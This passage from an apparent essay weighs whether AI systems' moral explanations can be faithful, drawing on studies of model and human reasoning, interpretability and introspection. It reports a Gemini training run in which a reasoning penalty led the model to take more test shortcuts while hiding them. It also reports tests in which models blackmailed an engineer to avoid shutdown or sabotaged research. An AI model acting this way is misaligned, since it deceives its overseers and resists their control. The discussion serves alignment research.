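On everyday cases, models overlapped with people by 0.350, while people overlapped with each other by 0.420. The divergence was therefore 0.650 between people and models and 0.580 among people, so only 0.070, about 11% of the divergence between people and models, goes beyond people's disagreement with each other. Machidon and colleagues call the 0.235 overlap for principles in the excuse cases the strongest divergence. It is the lowest overlap, but people hardly agreed with each other about those principles either, so only 4% of the divergence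 remains after the same subtraction. About a fifth remains where each judge had to pick a single reason. The figures for people and models pool the leading models with the smaller ones, so the leading models may be closer to people than the table suggests, or further away.

The remaining differences follow a pattern. When assessing excuses, people most often chose irrelevance to the duty as their main reason (37.9% of choices), while the leading models most often chose that something was morally wrong (57.0%). In one case, a driver is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?", and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the people marked it as irrelevant, since a thief owes the toll like anyone else, but every model marked it as morally wrong.

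The two reasons lead to different conclusions about the next case. Suppose the driver instead says, "No because I borrowed this car." This excuse is also irrelevant, but it involves no theft. A model that rejected the first excuse only because of the theft would have no reason to reject this one. If it rejected this one too, as most models probably would, the theft was not its whole reason for rejecting the first. Someone who relied on the model's stated reason would therefore predict the second verdict wrongly, even though the model was right both times.

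In the excuse cases, the models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did, and cited harm, respect and justice more. Promise-keeping was the principle people cited most, at 26.9% of their choices. In the everyday cases, respect made up 25.7% of the leading models' choices and 18.4% of people's. Machidon and colleagues suggest that models tend to identify rudeness or a crossed boundary where people see broken trust. The study had five human judges of broadly Central European background, so some of the difference may reflect their particular habits. The researchers also hand-picked the cases for moral substance, so the figures may not hold for moral questions in general.

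The leading models gave much more uniform reasons than people did. Someone who asks three of them for independent opinions on a family quarrel will probably get much the same reasons from each, and may mistake this agreement for strong support.

None of this shows what caused the verdicts, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. They treat a model's stated reasons as something people can inspect and dispute, not as evidence of how it reached its answer. Their answer form also lists the verdict before the reasons, so a model that fills it in from the top gives its verdict before it writes any reasons. The human judges may not know their own reasons either, although shared reasons are more informative between people who see situations in the same way. Machidon and colleagues measured whether models justify their verdicts as people do, and a model could score perfectly on this while misreporting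 every cause of its verdicts.

### High-minded reasons and ordinary choices

Researchers can also compare a model's reasons with its own choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas. In one, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The others concern a runaway trolley, a lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. The models gave more than 600 answers under instructions to answer directly, to reason step by step or to respond as a moral philosopher.

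Other language models then placed each answer on a scale devised by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that moral reasoning develops through six stages.

| Stage | Typical reasons | Models' answers | Typical adults (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Avoiding punishment, self-interest | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | What others expect | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Rules and social order | 10% | 50% |
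| 5 | Rights and social contracts | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | 31% | 5% |

The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, though only about a fifth of adults are in those stages. Model size and instructions made little difference, and even the smallest model averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism". They think training that rewards answers people find ethically appropriate has taught models to talk like mature moral thinkers without developing as moral thinkers do.

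The scale can't support such a strong conclusion. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists dispute Kohlberg's theory, and they use it only to compare models with a known human pattern. But one of their sources for this pattern is the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The participants gave no reasons that could be scored on Kohlberg's scale. Even if the human figures are right, it is unclear why a sincere model should match them. A professor of ethics would probably also score 5 or 6 on all six dilemmas, and we wouldn't infer from that that the professor was only imitating moral thought.

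Kasat and colleagues also overinterpret the models' consistency. The average stage varied only from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley, and they conclude that the models gave "logically indistinguishable responses" to different problems. But a stage is a kind of reason, and two reasons of the same kind can differ in every other way. "The patient has a right to know" and "the owner has a right to the bread" both appeal to rights, but the second wouldn't help a doctor decide what to tell a patient.

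Using models as judges adds a further doubt. The three judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, agreed closely, giving average stages of 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. However, all three have had the kind of training under suspicion, so they may all overrate talk of dignity and universal rights. Kasat and colleagues did not check the scores against human raters. They admit that the argument may be circular, since Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what the training rewards. The published figures are also not entirely consistent. The percentages in the table imply an average stage of about 5.1, but the 13 models' averages come to about 5.4.

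As a partial control, Kasat and colleagues point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model with less training in how to talk about ethics. If such training produces the lofty language, this model should use less of it. Its moral vocabulary was sparser, but its average stage was 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1's and higher than GPT-4o's 5.22, so the scores don't support that explanation.

Across all the models in the study, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models, however, regularly gave stage 5 or 6 reasons but made choices that better fitted stage 3 or 4. For example, a model might argue that a human life outranks any property right, then tell Heinz to obey the law and not steal the drug. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, both of which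 have had extra training in reasoning.

This is better evidence than the stages alone because it compares two parts of the same answer. If the judges overrated every argument by the same amount, they would find a mismatch in all the models, but that wouldn't explain why the mismatch was much larger in some. However, Kohlberg classified reasons, not choices. Heinz might decide not to steal the drug because he fears prison or because he believes that nobody may put his own family above the law. A choice therefore has a stage only if someone assigns it one, and a thoughtful argument for an unexpected choice could look like a mismatch.

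When a model's explanation really does conflict with its choice, the stated reasons can't be the full cause of that choice, because they support a different one. But an explanation can match a choice without giving its cause. Ruth's robot said it had told Daniel because she was in danger. That reason fitted its choice perfectly, but the robot had actually told him because she asked it not to. A consistency check can expose some unfaithful explanations, but it would miss that one.

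### Moral concepts inside the model

If a model's words are poor evidence of its reasons, researchers can look at its internal activity. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space: the further a point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

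Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked inside 14 open models for the five concerns that moral foundations theory in psychology puts at the root of moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave the models about 200 short scenarios for each concern. To find the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to care, for example, they subtracted its average activity over contrasting scenarios from its average over scenarios about care. They then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without showing the models the labels.

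Seven of the 14 models had been trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. All seven had all five directions, though the separation was sometimes weak. Given a post about a concern and a post about something else, the corresponding direction ranked the first higher more than 55% of the time in every case, compared with 50% for guessing. Later training strengthened some directions, such as care in the smaller Llama model, and weakened others, including all five in one Qwen model.

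This makes the simplest form of the ventriloquism hypothesis less plausible. If later training had supplied only a vocabulary, the models should have had little moral structure beforehand, but they had some, and it influenced what they did. Yu and colleagues added a multiple of a direction to a model's internal activity while it filled in a questionnaire about moral values. The model put more weight on care when they pushed towards it and less when they pushed away. The effect grew roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern.

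They also broke the directions down into smaller features with a second network, which learns to rebuild the model's activity from a few active features at a time. In one Llama model, the care direction divided into features for physical suffering and for emotional distress. In 17 of 20 comparisons, pushing on ten features at once changed the questionnaire answers at least as much as pushing on the whole direction. A true causal explanation of a moral verdict might therefore be able to cite something as specific as "emotional distress".

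These experiments show that the concepts can affect moral answers, but not that they produced any particular verdict. An outside intervention may change a model's answers in ways that its ordinary processing does not, and agreeing with a general statement about compassion is different from deciding whether to tell Daniel. The obvious next experiment is to ask a model why it condemned an act, suppress the concept it cites and see whether the verdict changes. If the model says it condemned the act "because it hurt her" but condemns it just as firmly when care is suppressed, the explanation was probably false. This test is like rerunning Ruth's robot without her request for secrecy, but it changes the model instead of the story, so it can also test reasons that can't be removed without making it a different story.

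Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, try to read concepts directly from a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of this lens in *Circuits Updates*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, and some positions contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts a layer's activity into clusters, calculates a separate table for each and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. In tests, it was better than the original at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like findings a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

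A reading of this kind could catch an omission. If the concept "secret" was active inside Ruth's robot while it was deciding, but it mentioned only danger in its explanation, the manufacturer would have a reason to investigate. It would not have proof, because a concept can be present without affecting the decision or can count in the opposite direction, as with the highlighted pictures that Rudin criticised.

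Anthropic's team has changed its plans in response to such results. It used to aim for a complete account of how a network works, broken into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey reports that this has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible. He adds that Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for models in use on such tools. They are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team has stopped giving priority to the global explanation that premise 4 of the incompatibility argument requires and is working on local ones. Such a translation is also an explanation in fluent prose, so it may be wrong in the same way as the model's own account. However, it is derived from the activity that produced the decision, and researchers can test it by changing that activity.

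### Training that changes the reasons

Two results from 2026 suggest that training can either separate the reasons a model gives from how it acts or use those reasons to improve how it acts.

The first is an accident at Google, described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures. During this small run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts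 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The fall of 61% exaggerates how far the model stopped mentioning its shortcuts, since it still mentioned nearly two thirds of them at the end. If it had taken 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them unmentioned, a 26% increase would bring the total to 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have quadrupled, but mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The model seems mostly to have used fewer of the telltale words. Even so, the penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, and the model took more of them. In a comparable run, after Google had removed the written reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

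The same thing could happen to moral explanations. If the manufacturer of Ruth's robot found a line such as "she wants this kept secret, so I'll tell her son" in its reasoning, it would be tempted to penalise lines like that. The robot could avoid the penalty by respecting secrets or by no longer mentioning them, and the second might be easier to learn. If the robot only stopped mentioning them, its explanations would look better but its conduct would stay the same, and the manufacturer would have lost the clue that revealed the fault. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

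The second result comes from Anthropic, whose researchers had found that AI models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. The tests gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

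| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more discussion of the AI's ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

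The AI did the right thing in every example in the second row, but training on those examples helped only a little. Examples that also explained the AI's conduct helped far more. The last row is the most surprising because the AI only gives advice in those conversations. A user wants to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI advises them carefully. Training on this advice improved how the model acted when it faced a dilemma itself, and used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the row above.

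The quality of the reasons mattered as much as their presence. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misconduct fell only to 19%, even though the model was still trained on conversations full of ethical advice.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved scores on those tests but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. The model trained on the advice did best on an older version of the audit. This bears on premise 2. If good conduct followed a pattern that no explanation could convey, a model should learn it better from many examples than from a few explanations, yet here the explanations did better. McDowell's point about teaching may account for this, since a model that has read vast amounts of human writing already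 has much of what it needs to learn from a hint. But almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so the experiment covers an easy part of ethics. Lindsey also warns that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A model can avoid Google's penalty on its reasoning by leaving something out, but it can't imitate the good explanations in Anthropic's advice without writing an explanation. Anthropic's examples also contained no private reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that a user sees, so their method put no pressure on the private text where a bad motive might appear.

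The tests measured whether the model behaved better, not whether its explanations were true. Its behavior could improve while its explanations were false, because a model that learns from admirable explanations also learns to produce them. It still misbehaved in roughly 1% of tests, and it might have given admirable explanations for that too.

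## Whether humans meet both demands

People also explain bad conduct in admirable terms, and often believe what they say. Some writers on AI conclude that it is unfair to make both demands of a machine, because no human has met both.

This objection doesn't refute the incompatibility argument. If no short set of principles determines what is right, a person who always acted rightly would also follow a pattern too long to explain, so the argument implies that humans can't meet both demands either. But the demands would look less reasonable if the people we already trust with moral decisions fell far short of them.

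People fall short of both demands in one well-studied respect. The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses are present. For example, the more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in another room, the less likely any one of them is to help. The researchers asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other witnesses had influenced them, and participants insisted that they had not.

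### What people know about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected this and other evidence that people misreport the causes of what they do. In one of their own experiments, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

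Another experiment is closer to moral judgment. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version said these features had made them like him less, but their dislike of him had made the features seem irritating.

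Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing what caused it. Their explanations are right when the real cause is plausible. The experiments can't show how often that happens, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong (though they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect). They also acknowledged that the witnesses to an emergency had a motive to deny that something so trivial had stopped them from helping.

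*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stockings experiment, objects that the experiment tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. A shopper may be aware of comparing the stockings and choosing a pair. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but the shopper's explanation still left out the position of the stockings.

More recent evidence is more favourable to people. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or the quality of the plot. The researchers then asked participants how much weight they had given each attribute and compared their answers with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation, where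 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 in the one with films. Observers who had seen all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

These reports are short global explanations. Nine numbers described 100 decisions fairly well, and one number was enough for the many participants who looked at a single attribute. But the researchers had listed the attributes in advance, and position on a table was not among them. The two sets of experiments suggest that people know roughly how much they cared about the considerations in front of them but are much worse at noticing an influence they weren't considering. The newer experiments included no moral choices. If the same holds for those, a carer could say how far danger outweighed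 a patient's wish for secrecy, but might not know that tiredness also affected the decision.

The causes that people missed would have been easy to state, like the hints that language models leave out of their written reasoning. So people's misreporting doesn't support the incompatibility argument either.

### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues interviewed 30 students about stories designed to be offensive but harmless. In the best known, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Students who condemned them often mentioned the danger of inbreeding or emotional harm, and the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many students gave up one reason after another but still judged the act wrong, and some said they just knew it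 was. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

The team never published the study in a journal, and Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged its interpretation in 2015, finding that many people don't believe such an act could be as harmless as the story says. A person who still expects harm hasn't run out of reasons, and once the researchers allowed for this, little dumbfounding remained. Cillian McHugh and colleagues produced the effect in new interviews in 2017, but its frequency depended on whether they counted only people who admitted that they had no reason or also those who simply repeated that the act was wrong. The second response is ambiguous, because "they're brother and sister" may be a person's whole reason, and a listener who shares their outlook may find it sufficient.

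A dumbfounded person who says "I can't explain it" gives no explanation but at least doesn't mislead anyone, because listeners know they have none to rely on.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found people explaining moral positions they had not taken. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated topical issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed reversed versions of those statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed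 to.

The researchers then asked participants to read out three of their answers and explain them. Two of the three now meant the opposite of what the participant had marked. Participants corrected slightly less than half of these reversed answers, usually assuming they had misread the question, and 69% accepted at least one. They corrected extreme answers more often, but 31% of the answers at the ends of the scale still went uncorrected. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. Many participants went on to argue coherently for the reverse of their original position.

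The reasons participants gave for a reversed answer can't have produced their original rating, since those reasons support the opposite view, and the participants showed no sign of knowing this. Sincerity is therefore weak evidence that a moral explanation is faithful. Participants did have some excuse for trusting the sheet of paper, especially as the experimenter read the answer back ("so you do agree that…?"). The result also doesn't show that people are wrong about their reasons when nobody has tampered with their answers.

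### How much an agent can communicate

Dorobantu and Wilks claim that the true explanations of human action are as opaque as much of machine decision-making. Wilks made the same claim earlier in *A moral companion*, crediting the philosopher John Gray. In their joint article, they argue that we couldn't learn what someone was thinking from a full record of their brain activity, just as we can't learn what a computer is doing from its circuits. They also cite Freud and Dennett in arguing that introspection is no guide to our real motives. "No guide" is too strong given what Morris and colleagues found, but the comparison between humans and machines is otherwise reasonable.

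To explain how people and machines nonetheless differ, Dorobantu and Wilks turn to the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, proposes a ratio called the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

An agent with a high factor can share only a tiny part of what it computes. Lawrence gives these rough figures for a desktop computer and a person.

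| | Computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 10 billion | 1 billion billion (?) |
| Bits communicated per second | 1 billion | 100 |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10¹⁶ |

The figure for human communication rounds up a published estimate of 60 bits per second for talking or reading. The figure for the brain is far less certain because it estimates the computing power needed to simulate a brain, which nobody knows how to do, and the question mark is Lawrence's own. The ratio also divides calculations by bits, which are different things. Lawrence (2026) also expresses the contrast as time, estimating that a computer would need 20 minutes to communicate one second of its computation and a person would need 5 billion years. If each calculation counts as one bit, the earlier figures give 10 seconds and about 300 million years, so we can safely conclude only that the gap is enormous.

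Lawrence then suggests, as an acknowledged speculation, that people evolved to model each other's minds and their own because they can share so little, and that consciousness may be a result. Dorobantu and Wilks go further, suggesting that the same limit may explain why people learn from a few examples when machines need millions. They point to a "striking correlation" between how much each can share and how many examples each needs. But they compare only two kinds of agent, and any two differences between them would correlate.

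Even if the figures were exact, the ratio would show only that people can't report everything their brains do, and an explanation can be true without including everything. Lawrence retells a scene by the screenwriter Beau Willimon in which a woman is sitting in silence when her partner comes home, realises what has happened to her mother, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she knows that her partner knows. Very few bits pass between them, but they are enough because the couple already share the rest of the context.

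The table also overstates the computer's advantage, since a computer can send a billion bits per second only to another machine. If it has to explain itself to Ruth, it can go no faster than she can take things in. At 100 bits per second, the desktop's factor is 100 million instead of 10, and a machine with as much computing power as Lawrence's estimate for the brain would have the same factor as a human. On this measure, Dorobantu and Wilks are right that people and machines are in a similar position when they explain themselves to a person, though the reason is the listener's limit rather than the speaker's.

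### The double standard

If people are opaque too, it may be wrong to expect more of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that regulators hold machines to a higher standard, probably because they overestimate how transparent people are. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords said that no AI system should make decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" for them. Nobody asks judges for such an explanation. They may say how much weight they gave each factor in a sentence, but not how their brains arrived at those weights. Research that Zerilli and colleagues cite also suggests that prejudicial news coverage affects judges much as it affects jurors, even when they try to be impartial.

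Zerilli and colleagues want humans and machines to meet the same standard, which is to give the kind of reasons people give each other, in terms of beliefs and aims. A machine could come close to this by telling a driver, for example, that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. They think the standard should be higher when the stakes are higher, whether a human or a machine decides. But they allow a stricter standard for machines that become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

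Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

But a mistaken belief about people doesn't settle what we should ask of machines. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the double standard argument into two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise, and there is good reason to, since two equally opaque decision-makers might both need to improve, and one might be much easier to improve than the other.

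The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that machines are often easier to examine than people. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stability system relied heavily on a single sensor, which failed. In the vocabulary that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That description is true but omits the fault that engineers had to fix. People can examine and change a machine's design in a way they can't examine or change a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people are more responsible for what a machine does than for what a brain does. They also mention that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy.

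The argument works well for investigators, but less well for passengers, who could do little with the wiring diagram. It also shows that a standard can be higher without being impossible to meet. A manufacturer can rerun a care robot with one fact changed, but nobody can reset a judge to the morning of a trial and try again with a different defendant. The fact that only machines can take such a test doesn't make it unfair to require it of them.

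Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks have no reasons to report. An image classifier may depend, for example, on one pixel's value raised to the seventh power and divided by the cube of another's, which matches no ordinary belief. This is less clearly true of language models, in which Yu and colleagues found directions for care and fairness. But nobody knows how much of a moral verdict such concepts account for.

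Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, would judge machines by whether they can help people understand why their decisions are correct. They argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend on this, not on transparency. Good human explanations often meet this standard even when they are wrong about what caused the decision. But if a justification had nothing to do with the robot's decision, Ruth can't use it to predict what the robot will do with her next secret.

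### Reasons as commitments

The philosopher Uwe Peters, replying to those who think people and machines are equally opaque, argues that a human explanation can help others predict the person's later decisions even if it was false when given. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and says it was for lack of experience, when the real cause was a foreign-sounding name. Colleagues will now expect the recruiter to reject other inexperienced applicants, and will complain if that doesn't happen. To avoid seeming inconsistent, the recruiter starts to decide by experience, so the stated reason becomes a cause of later decisions.

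Peters contrasts this with an opaque system whose decisions a second program explains. If the second program cites the wrong factor, its explanation will stay false until an engineer notices, because the second program has no influence on the system's decisions.

Part of his evidence comes from experiments like the one in the park. In the original version, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other one and asked why they had picked it. People failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later study of younger participants. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people come to like the swapped option more within seconds. Peters cites follow-up work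 in which participants kept choosing the face they had defended. He also cites a study of policy opinions in which the change in opinion lasted a week, especially among people who had given reasons for it.

The effect seems real, but it has a drawback that Peters doesn't stress. These people became committed to a view that an experimenter had secretly given them. Committing to a reason makes someone more predictable whether or not the reason is a good one.

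It also comes too late for the first applicant, who received a false explanation and may have lost the chance to complain of discrimination. Peters's evidence that people generally live up to their stated reasons is weak. He observes that accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare, but they would also be rare if nobody compared one decision with the next. Someone who denies that the presence of other witnesses stopped them from helping hasn't committed to anything that would make them help next time.

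Peters wrote about systems in which one program decides and another explains. A language model does both, and its earlier words become part of its input. Suppose Ruth's robot runs on such a model and tells her, falsely, that it informed Daniel because she was in danger. The next day, in the same conversation, she asks it to keep the surprise party secret. Its statement about danger is still part of its input and may affect what it does. Because a party is not dangerous, the robot may keep the secret, whereas it would have told Daniel if it had never given that explanation. The manufacturer could test this by giving the robot the request with and without the earlier explanation.

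This is close to what Peters describes, but the commitment is fragile. It disappears when the conversation ends, unless the robot stores what it said, and it doesn't bind other copies of the same model. It may also change under light pressure, as many moral answers did in Kim and Flanigan's experiment. Colleagues who hold a recruiter to a stated reason push the recruiter to be consistent, whereas a user may push a model to say whatever the user wants to hear.

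Training can make the influence last. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on ethical advice and its conduct improved, so reasons in a model's training text can govern what it later does. But Claude's developers chose those reasons, and Claude had not committed itself to them by explaining its own past decisions. To reproduce Peters's mechanism, the developers would have to collect the model's explanations of its own decisions, find new cases that those explanations would settle, and train it to decide accordingly.

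Such training might go wrong in two ways. The model could learn to give vaguer reasons, because it is easy to act consistently with "I weighed everything carefully." Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning makes this a realistic worry. Or the model could learn to act on the reasons it gives, even when they are bad. If the robot had said that sons should know what their mothers are hiding, the training would push it to tell Daniel about the party.

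A good reason can also be too simple. If the robot says "I told Daniel because you were in danger" and then has to tell relatives about every danger, it will betray the patient who has thought the matter over and refused treatment. A person can say "this is different, because he has made up his mind", and colleagues will accept the exception if it is a good one and the person keeps to it afterwards. A language model can produce that sentence too, and its developers can test whether it then treats the next such patient the same way.

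## Which demand should give way

Suppose a hospital wants a machine to decide when to tell relatives what patients have said in confidence, and two are for sale. One is an opaque network that wrongs the patient in 1 case out of 100. The other applies a written principle that any nurse can follow, but wrongs the patient in 4 cases out of 100. The hospital could put reliability first and buy the network, or put intelligibility first and buy the readable machine. It could also use machines only in cases simple enough for one to be both reliable and intelligible, or buy the network and add a second program to explain its decisions.

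### Results before reasons

Choosing the readable machine would wrong 300 more patients, and few of them would think an explanation made up for it. The philosopher Alex John London argued similarly in 2019 against critics who wanted doctors to avoid opaque systems even where simpler ones are less accurate. He points out that medicine has always used treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of prescribing lithium they were still unsure why it steadies moods. Doctors' own judgment is often opaque too. When they adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, it may be unclear what information they used.

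Explanations are worth more in a field like structural engineering, where people know the causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. In medicine, a convincing theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible because, in theory, this made cancer less likely to return. Only a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London therefore cares more about evidence that a system works than about an account of how it works. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients get something in return for the lost accuracy. But he would limit each system to specific tasks on which it had tested as reliable, much as doctors prescribe a drug for particular conditions. No set of tests could cover every situation to which a general ethic applies.

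*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability against this argument, partly on the grounds that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time when they rely on their own judgment, as they do whenever they reject a system's advice. If an opaque system is right 95% of the time but doctors accept its advice only half the time, patients get a correct diagnosis in 87.5% of cases. If an interpretable system is right 90% of the time and doctors accept its advice 90% of the time, the figure is 89%. London could answer that hospitals should try to change doctors' habits. The paper's defense also doesn't apply to a machine that acts without asking a doctor.

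London's argument is harder to apply to morality than to medicine. Doctors can count how many patients died, whatever they think of the treatment. The hospital can count the two machines' moral mistakes only by comparing their decisions with human verdicts, perhaps its ethics committee's, so the readable machine might be marked wrong in cases where its principle was right and the committee was wrong. Outcomes don't settle the matter either. If Ruth's robot had kept her secret and she had then broken her hip, doctors couldn't have determined from the injury whether she was entitled to take the risk.

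One of London's own examples shows why it matters what a test of accuracy measures. A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. This was correct, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide who could safely wait, some patients with asthma might have died. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network was accurate at predicting deaths but unsuitable for deciding who could wait, so people should check what a system predicts and use it only for that. A network trained on moral verdicts predicts what people would say, which isn't the same as what is right.

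London's argument carries over to wrongs that nearly everyone recognises, such as blackmail, because testers can count those about as reliably as doctors count deaths. They can also count contradictory verdicts on the same case. In disputed cases, however, nobody can count mistakes without first making a moral judgment, and anyone who wants to assess that judgment must examine the reasons for it.

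Mathematics is a purer example of results without understanding, although neither London nor the mathematicians quoted here compare it with moral machines. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. If the proof passes, mathematicians can rely on the theorem even if none of them can explain the proof's main idea. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners acknowledge that AI systems can now solve major open problems, but they object to how AI companies use such problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn it from a textbook. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which is the real goal, and that producing answers faster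 than anyone can absorb them may harm it.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects a whole community to work out what an AI's proof means, as communities have done with human proofs.

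The prizewinners want to understand results that are true, and they never suggest that they would accept a false theorem because its proof was easier to follow, so this doesn't support choosing intelligibility over truth. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. Moral machines have no equivalent, since even Bringsjord's theorem provers can't show that a moral code is right. Delay also does more harm in ethics. Mathematicians can take thirty years to understand a theorem, but Ruth had to live with the robot's decision from the evening it told Daniel.

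### Reasons people are owed

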